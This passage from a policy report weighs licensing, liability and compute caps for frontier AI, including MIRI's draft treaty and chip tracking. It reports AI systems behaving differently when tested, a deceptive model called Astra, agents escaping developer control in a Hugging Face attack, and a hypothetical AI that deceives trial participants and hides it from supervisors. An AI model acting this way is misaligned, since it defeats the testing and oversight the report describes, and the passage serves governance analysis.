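| Catches 40% of dangerous models | 6 | 9 | 6.9% |

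Even the poor test keeps four dangerous models off the market, so a licence can be useful well before evaluation science is mature. But the test also delays nine safe models. Whether this is worth it depends on how long the delay lasts and how bad the four catastrophes would have been.

A test might catch only 40 percent because models can behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model can do something similar without any engineer intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of safety tests, so it may recognize the artificial details of a test scenario. This matters most for models prone to deception, like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and examine the model's internal workings, but a regulator would struggle to know how much to discount a clean result.

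The best answer to the pass-mark problem is to make licensing depend on more than test scores. A regulator could refuse permission until outside experts had tried and failed to steal the weights, the company had shown that it could shut down every running copy within a few minutes, and independent evaluators had worked with the finished model for a month. An official can check each of these without knowing how to measure deception. *Certified Safe* already includes agreed security measures in its first gate, when there is no model to examine.

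A company could pass every gate on security and process and still release a dangerous model. These gates resemble the process-based rules of the European code, except that someone else must confirm that the process exists before the company can proceed. For well-understood hazards, such as theft or escape from a test environment, they probably achieve most of what a licence can today.

### Models that stay inside the company

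A licence for release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. It also would not have covered OpenAI's internal work on Astra in August, before the model's release. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned use, including use inside the company, first among the five main obstacles to its scheme. The Commons committee includes weak controls on internal use among the ten gaps it identifies.

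Strict testing before release could make this problem worse. During a six-month review, a developer can use its model internally to write code and do research, and the longer the review, the more the developer gains by keeping its best models in-house.

The obvious remedy is to regulate earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator monitor training and estimate the model's capabilities at checkpoints, to see whether they are growing faster than the developer forecast. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from it. But outsiders may never hear about an internal experiment. A regulator can detect a very large training run from the computing power it uses, but would usually depend on the company to report what staff did with the model afterwards.

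### Do licences protect the companies that already have them?

The fixed costs of a licence weigh most on the smallest applicants. If approval cost $50 million, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on approval, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Incumbents could also press for requirements that match their own methods, and a regulator that had worked with them for years might come to see those methods as the only safe ones.

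Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made some people suspect that OpenAI, which led the field, wanted to keep out competitors. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which did not require a licence. That does not fit the theory neatly, though it is easier to endorse licensing in general than a particular bill.

Legislators can limit the damage by exempting companies far from the frontier. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion, so no ordinary start-up would need one. However, a smaller company with a dangerous model would face lighter checks, and a challenger would face the full burden just as it became a serious rival. Deadlines for the regulator and public money for the tests would help the challenger, but a missed deadline should not mean automatic approval, as it did under the 1938 drug law.

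*Certified Safe* also raises a concern about competition, because examiners would see every developer's most valuable secrets and some might later work for a rival. The paper therefore recommends strict rules on information and personnel at the regulator.

### What the examiner depends on

*Certified Safe* chose the FAA as its model because of the agency's excellent safety record. The paper, published in 2024, reported only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that could push the nose down contributed to both crashes. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. The aircraft had passed a demanding compulsory review, but the review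 relied partly on what Boeing's staff chose to tell the examiners.

An AI examiner would depend on the applicant even more. No regulator could test everything a frontier model can do in 45 days, so the examiners would start from the company's own account of the dangers. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would also plan the experiments. The regulator can add an experiment to investigate odd results if an engineer who saw them reports them, but if she keeps quiet, the model may pass every experiment on the list, much as Massengill's medicine passed its tests for flavour and fragrance.

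Licensing also gives managers a reason not to run some tests, because the company would have to disclose the results and an unexpected finding could delay the launch by months. In a company with a poor safety culture, staff would soon learn which tests to skip.

Certification can also weaken developers' good habits. The test in the table catches 40 percent of dangerous models. Suppose there are ten such models, and that without any law the developers' safety teams would have held back five. If the teams stop holding models back because the government now decides, six reach the public instead of five. If the teams stay as careful as before and the test catches 40 percent of what they miss, only three do.

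Regulators can reduce this dependence by running some tests of their own choosing, demanding raw results and punishing concealment more heavily than failure. They also need employees who will talk to them. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger whistleblower protection by the time any licensing scheme begins. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a developer's records, but according to ARI, a policy group, it provides no channel for employees to report violations.

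## Liability for catastrophic harm

Liability leaves the decision to launch with the company and makes it pay if the launch does harm. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should rely mainly on liability. He starts from a standard problem in economics, which is that a developer collects the profit from a risky model while strangers bear most of the danger. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would treat the danger as one of its own costs.

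Suppose a model has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A developer that must pay for the damage will spend $3 million a year on monitoring that halves the risk, because this cuts its expected loss by $5 million. It will not spend $8 million on the same improvement. The government does not need to know that the monitoring exists, which is a great advantage if companies understand their models better than officials do.

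Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can estimate the damage from each tonne, but they have no such estimate for a training run. Weil would instead have courts set damages after an AI system has caused harm, when people can often trace the harm to a particular model.

If a safety team gets odd test results a week before a launch, liability leaves the company free to go ahead but gives the chief executive a financial reason to wait, provided she expects to lose in court if the results turn out to matter.

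### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that pose a large risk even when everyone takes care. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat developing unpredictable AI systems the same way.

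If a developer took every established precaution and its model still helped a criminal shut down a power grid, the victims would probably lose under negligence and win under strict liability. Weil thinks the difference also affects what companies do beforehand. Under negligence, a company has a reason to adopt known safeguards, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if it adopted those safeguards, so it has a reason to look for better ones.

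Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan points out that strangers also share in a model's benefits. A freely available model that finds software flaws might help a few attackers and many more defenders. If its developer had to pay for all the attacks and earned nothing from helping defenders, it might withhold a model that would make the public safer. In a negligence case, the court can weigh the benefits against the harm. Weil would have governments subsidise the benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm.

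The two also disagree about existing law. In his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution, so a company that did its best with an uncontrollable model could escape liability. Ramakrishnan disputes this, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. AI developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions, but he found no case in which one defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

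Victims may still struggle to prove carelessness, because they need evidence from inside the company and experts to explain it. Ramakrishnan expects many of the best experts to have friends at the companies they would testify against, or to own shares in them. He would let a jury find a developer negligent without further evidence if its model did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

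In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The EU's rules on defective products cover software, but negligence claims still depend on each member state's own law.

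### The most a company can lose

Both kinds of liability have trouble with harm too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the company has assets of $50 billion, it can lose at most that amount, whatever a court orders. Its own expected loss is:

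0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The company therefore faces only 5 percent of the expected harm it creates. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $25 million to the company. If the safeguard cost $100 million, a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Such a company would also pay nothing to keep a $1 trillion catastrophe from becoming a $5 trillion one. Weil also argues in his Noema essay that further harm is irrelevant to a company's finances once the damages would bankrupt it.

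Managers may care about more than money. Some developers have far more than $50 billion, but Ramakrishnan expects that the worst catastrophes would bankrupt even the richest developers.

He argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does, because a careful company can hope to pay no damages. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among several levels of safety. The table adds what each level would cost the company under strict liability.

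| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Company's cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is easily the best for the public, but under strict liability the company saves most by choosing the basic one. If the rule is negligence instead, and courts would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the advanced regime costs the company $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one, so the company upgrades.

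Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak. Even if courts treated anything less as negligent, adopting the comprehensive regime would cost the company $200 million, while keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy would cost $60 million. Negligence liability therefore reduces underspending on safety but does not eliminate it.

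Liability can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the verdict. The developer might gamble on a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive, since a second disaster could hardly make its finances worse.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil first proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount of coverage rising with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Before training, the amount would depend on the capabilities the developer expects, and before release on those it has measured. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not train or release the model. The requirement would work like a licence from a private examiner, the insurer, which would have its own money at stake.

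If the law made the $50 billion company buy $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year, raising the company's expected cost from $50 million to $250 million. That is still only a quarter of the expected harm it creates, but it could be enough to make the $100 million safeguard worth buying. An insurer that noticed the safeguard could cut the premium by $100 million, and the company's own expected loss would fall by $25 million, for a total saving of $125 million.

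However, insurers may not be able to offer enough cover. In a November 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic stated that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Legislators could require only the cover that insurers do sell, but the largest losses would then remain uncovered. Requiring more than that would amount to a ban if developers could not raise the capital themselves.

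Insurers would also struggle to set the premium. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They would have to inspect developers much as a regulator does, and an insurer competing for customers might be lax. Smaller harms are easier to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far.

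The United States dealt with uninsurable nuclear accidents by capping liability. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators owe to the maximum insurance available to the industry. They think offering AI developers a similar cap could encourage them to accept strict safety standards. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, so that they keep looking for ways to reduce it.

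### Punitive damages for near misses

Because courts cannot collect enough after a catastrophe, Weil would have them award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all.

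The jury then decides that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages. A large developer could pay that, and its rivals would learn what it costs to deploy a model they do not control. The attack on Hugging Face might have made a good test case, because OpenAI lost control of its agents without causing a catastrophe.

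Weil concedes that current law is an obstacle to awarding these punitive damages. American courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensatory damages, and here they would be 200 times as large. There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Courts could change these rules, but Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to.

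The award would also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. If the jury put it at 0.1 percent instead of 0.2, the company would save $1 billion. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and must make it before any model has failed. This is a fair answer, but a rough estimate can be enough for a regulator to require a month of testing, while a jury has to use its estimate to set a specific dollar amount.

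A more basic weakness is that the plan depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, the company would expect to pay about $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Weil accepts that his plan works poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk untouched. A company could train its model never to lie to patients without making it less likely to deceive its developers about something more important. Weil proposes basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That would help, but the jury would have to estimate this reduction as well.

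### Two attempts to stop development through the courts

Plaintiffs can also ask a judge to stop dangerous conduct before it causes a catastrophe. Two such requests are pending against AI developers, and neither is a classic claim for damages.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and are asking the court to freeze work on the most advanced models. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

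Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They argue that the companies know the danger and have no reliable way to control it.

A company's limited assets do not weaken a court order the way they weaken damages. But to grant the order, the judge would have to accept that a state business law can halt an entire line of research, mainly because of harm that has not happened yet. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later, his request was easier to grant because he relied on a specific attack and asked for changes to the company's practices.

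Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, alleging deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face attack and a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

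Florida's lawyers argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", a metaphor that an Anthropic board member had used to argue against binding pledges. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This is a fair objection, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue.

Both requests would remove liability's main advantage, which is that the state doesn't have to know which precautions are enough. If Uthmeier wins, a judge in Highlands County will have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and whether OpenAI has one. This is much the same work as licensing, but the judge would have no technical staff.

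### How industry habits set the legal standard

American courts often judge reasonable care by an industry's customs and standards, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The legal standard for an AI company can therefore rise because some of its competitors have good safety habits, or fall because poor habits are common across the industry. If every leading developer lets outside experts test its models for a month before release, a company that allows them three days will have trouble convincing a jury that it was careful. If no other developer allows outside testing, three days may seem more than adequate.

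However, following industry custom does not always protect a defendant from liability. In 1932 an American court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly sailed without one. A receiver cost very little compared with the cargo that was lost. An AI developer might lose a similar case if it tested hacking agents with a live internet connection, even if its rivals did the same, because disconnecting the agents would have been easy.

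Voluntary promises can gain legal force through negligence law. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's voluntary risk management framework could already carry weight in negligence cases. Similarly, people harmed by a stolen model could point out that Anthropic delayed a training run to improve its security, and ask why the defendant had not done the same.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this effect. A developer that caused a catastrophe would owe extra damages, and its directors would be personally liable, if it had neglected a specific precaution that a comparable company already used and that could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The most careful company would then largely set the standard for comparable developers, and it would have a commercial reason to publicise its safeguards.

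A negligence standard can also give cautious people inside a company more influence. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the industry's best practices may protect the company from liability. She can't make that argument under strict liability, because careful companies also pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan worries that this would leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers who are less attentive to the risks.

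### What staff are willing to write down

Suppose an engineer describes odd results in a memo, the company launches the model anyway, and people die. The memo could show a jury that the company knew of the danger, which might justify punitive damages. If she had mentioned the results only in conversation, the victims' families might never have found out. A company lawyer who anticipates this may advise staff to raise concerns by phone, although a good safety culture depends on people recording them.

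The same fear can discourage a company from testing at all. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive, because plaintiffs can use a test that finds harm as evidence. He considers the problem more serious in AI because society relies heavily on the developers to discover the risks.

The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after OpenAI's chatbot allegedly encouraged him, shows how both sides can use such evidence. His family cites the single week of safety tests for GPT-4o and alleges that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, and cites the safety scorecard it published. A company deciding whether to keep safety records therefore cannot be sure which side they will help. Executives may conclude from the San Francisco suit that speaking openly about catastrophe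 carries a similar uncertainty.

Liability can also reward developers for publishing a model's weights, which is a riskier way to release it. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do, and victims of a cyberattack may be able to prove that the model was involved. This is much harder to prove once the weights are published. Strict liability does not remove this incentive to publish, but negligence liability partly offsets it, because a jury may decide that publishing was careless.

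To discourage developers from staying ignorant of harms, Ramakrishnan proposes that a developer that injured someone should owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Legislatures could also stop plaintiffs from using internal safety reports in court, as many American states do for hospitals' reviews of medical errors. Staff could then write more freely, but victims would lose some of their best evidence.

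Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully correct the incentives. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law, the law of injuries and damages, was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check this work before anyone is hurt.

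## Limits on computing power

Licensing and liability both require someone to judge how dangerous a model is or how careful its developer was. A limit on training compute avoids that judgement because it depends only on how many arithmetic operations are used to train the model, which regulators count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk, but recommends it because governments can measure it and act on it early. Compute is also expensive, which limits the number of companies to watch. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train frontier models, and each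 does so only once or twice a year.

The chips come from even fewer suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory the processors need. A government that wanted to track AI chips could start at a handful of factories.

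### Thresholds and caps

The European and Californian laws use compute only as a threshold that triggers duties, set at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. Developers may still train models above these thresholds, whereas a cap would prohibit it.

A standard formula gives a good estimate of the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

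Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

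Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their top speed, could train such a model in about six weeks. The computing power used would be well above the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Neither law would stop the training run, but EU law would require the developer to assess the model's systemic risks. The developer would have no obligations under California's SB 53.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. At that rate, a developer's training compute would grow from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 17 months.

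### A draft treaty with a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a draft treaty whose central measure is a cap on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is meant to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers think the halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each would have a veto.

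| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer discloses code, data and planned compute; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed it 36 times over. Several models that people already use would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep running such models, but nobody could train another of that size without a special exemption.

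In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This is a good argument for a low cap, but it doesn't show why the cap should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. The drafters call their numbers guesses, and the treaty's technical body could change them.

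To enforce the cap, governments would have to control the chips. Within 120 days they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Private owners could still own their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

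The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 at half its top speed performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which matches the paper's results. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold within about a week, but would need about two years to break the ban.

Inspectors would also have to verify what the declared chips are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Connecting the chips with slow cables would also make training harder, because chips exchange far more data while training a model than while running a finished one. If inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips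 off. Much of this comes from nuclear inspections, in which the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

Countries could respond to a violation of the treaty with sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would authorise, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence.

### Who supports a cap in 2026

Supporters of a cap disagree widely about how high it should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals. MIRI's cap is the lowest, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would start at 10^25, and the other two would allow anything up to 10^27 but require licences from 10^25. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote one of these two, and the lead author of the other was Andrea Miotti, who had earlier worked on a draft treaty described in *An international treaty to implement a global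 compute cap*. The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest, so a "compute cap" could stop development below today's frontier or allow at most about 17 more months of growth at the recent pace.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay, would instead limit how companies divide their compute. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested requiring American developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that companies use no more than 15 percent to make models more capable, compared with 64 percent in its example of a company today. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway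 self-improvement by a year. They would use that year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

A limit on how a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities could start in one country, but it relies more on the company than a limit on total computing power does. An auditor has to decide whether an experiment was meant to improve safety or capabilities, and many experiments do both. With a limit on the total, the auditor can count operations without deciding what they were for.

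Other evidence of support is less specific. Lifland and colleagues describe an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A person could agree with the letter or with the majority in the poll and still oppose a cap.

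The American government opposes any such treaty. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Four days later he ruled out working with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had urged leaders to adopt guardrails for AI, which is a much broader request than a cap.

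Trump's government is willing to restrict a rival's computing power but refuses a limit that would also bind American companies. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that his November warning came days after the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Either government could start tracking chips without waiting for the other.

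### Better algorithms

Even with political support, a fixed cap would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of ten, with a plausible range from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from one method but forecasts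 something nearer 20 over the next year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 | Time until it takes 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |

The treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately for up to 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep it lower. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. If it fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would become fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would soon be looking for individual computers. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can do that much computation in just over a day, so if 10^20 FLOP is enough, no cap could work.

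A better defense of caps is that progress in algorithms may itself depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that bring larger gains in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of the apparent progress would not have happened if developers had not kept increasing their compute. A cap might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that threatens to undermine it.

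This is encouraging for a cap, but the evidence is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, rather than rely on the trend slowing by itself. The ban would not cover fields such as medical diagnosis. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their proposal regulates what scientists may study and publish as well as what companies may build, and new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

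### Compute used after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses compute that doesn't count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. A company could stay below a cap on training compute by training a smaller model and using more compute on each answer.

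The draft treaty closes part of this gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to the first stage of training, so its inclusion matters. For models that have finished training, Barnett, who helped write the treaty, suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that dangerous amounts of extra computation may be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

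A cap on training has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a few are enough to run it. Deleting a dangerous model would not reassure other countries, because nobody could prove that no copy survived. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

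The treaty may already be late. Its drafters allowed people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. If today's models are dangerous enough to need monitoring whenever they run, inspectors would have a far larger job than the drafters planned.

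### Hidden chips

A cap also depends on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well governments could do this and concluded that hidden data centres are the weakest point. Inspectors can monitor a site they know about and, as a last resort, cut its power. They can track new chips because so few factories make them. But researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers would trace most of the rest with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

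The table combines their detection findings with the time each site would need to exceed a cap at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100s at a hidden site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
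| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

A low cap is much harder to enforce than a high one. A site with 1,000 chips, which inspectors could easily miss, would exceed MIRI's cap in under two weeks but would need three years to exceed one at 10^26. But the higher cap allows far more dangerous models. MIRI concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and says it put safety ahead of ease of enforcement.

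The 10,000-chip figure is based on one analysis of satellite images, which identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the table does not account for attempts to hide sites. A government that disguised its cooling equipment might hide a site of 10,000 chips or more.

### The cost of a cap

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. A cap at that level would bind start-ups and universities as well as the richest developers, and most of the models it prevented would probably have been harmless. A company that wanted a better translation model would have to justify an exemption. American and Chinese inspectors could each block the other country's approved projects, and might do so for commercial reasons.

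Defenders answer that people would keep the models they already have, and that the technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. They accept that the treaty would have real drawbacks, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify them. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably reject the treaty without disputing its technical design.

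Limits on computing power achieve little if only one country adopts them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about the United States acting alone, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and steal.

### How little a cap asks of the company

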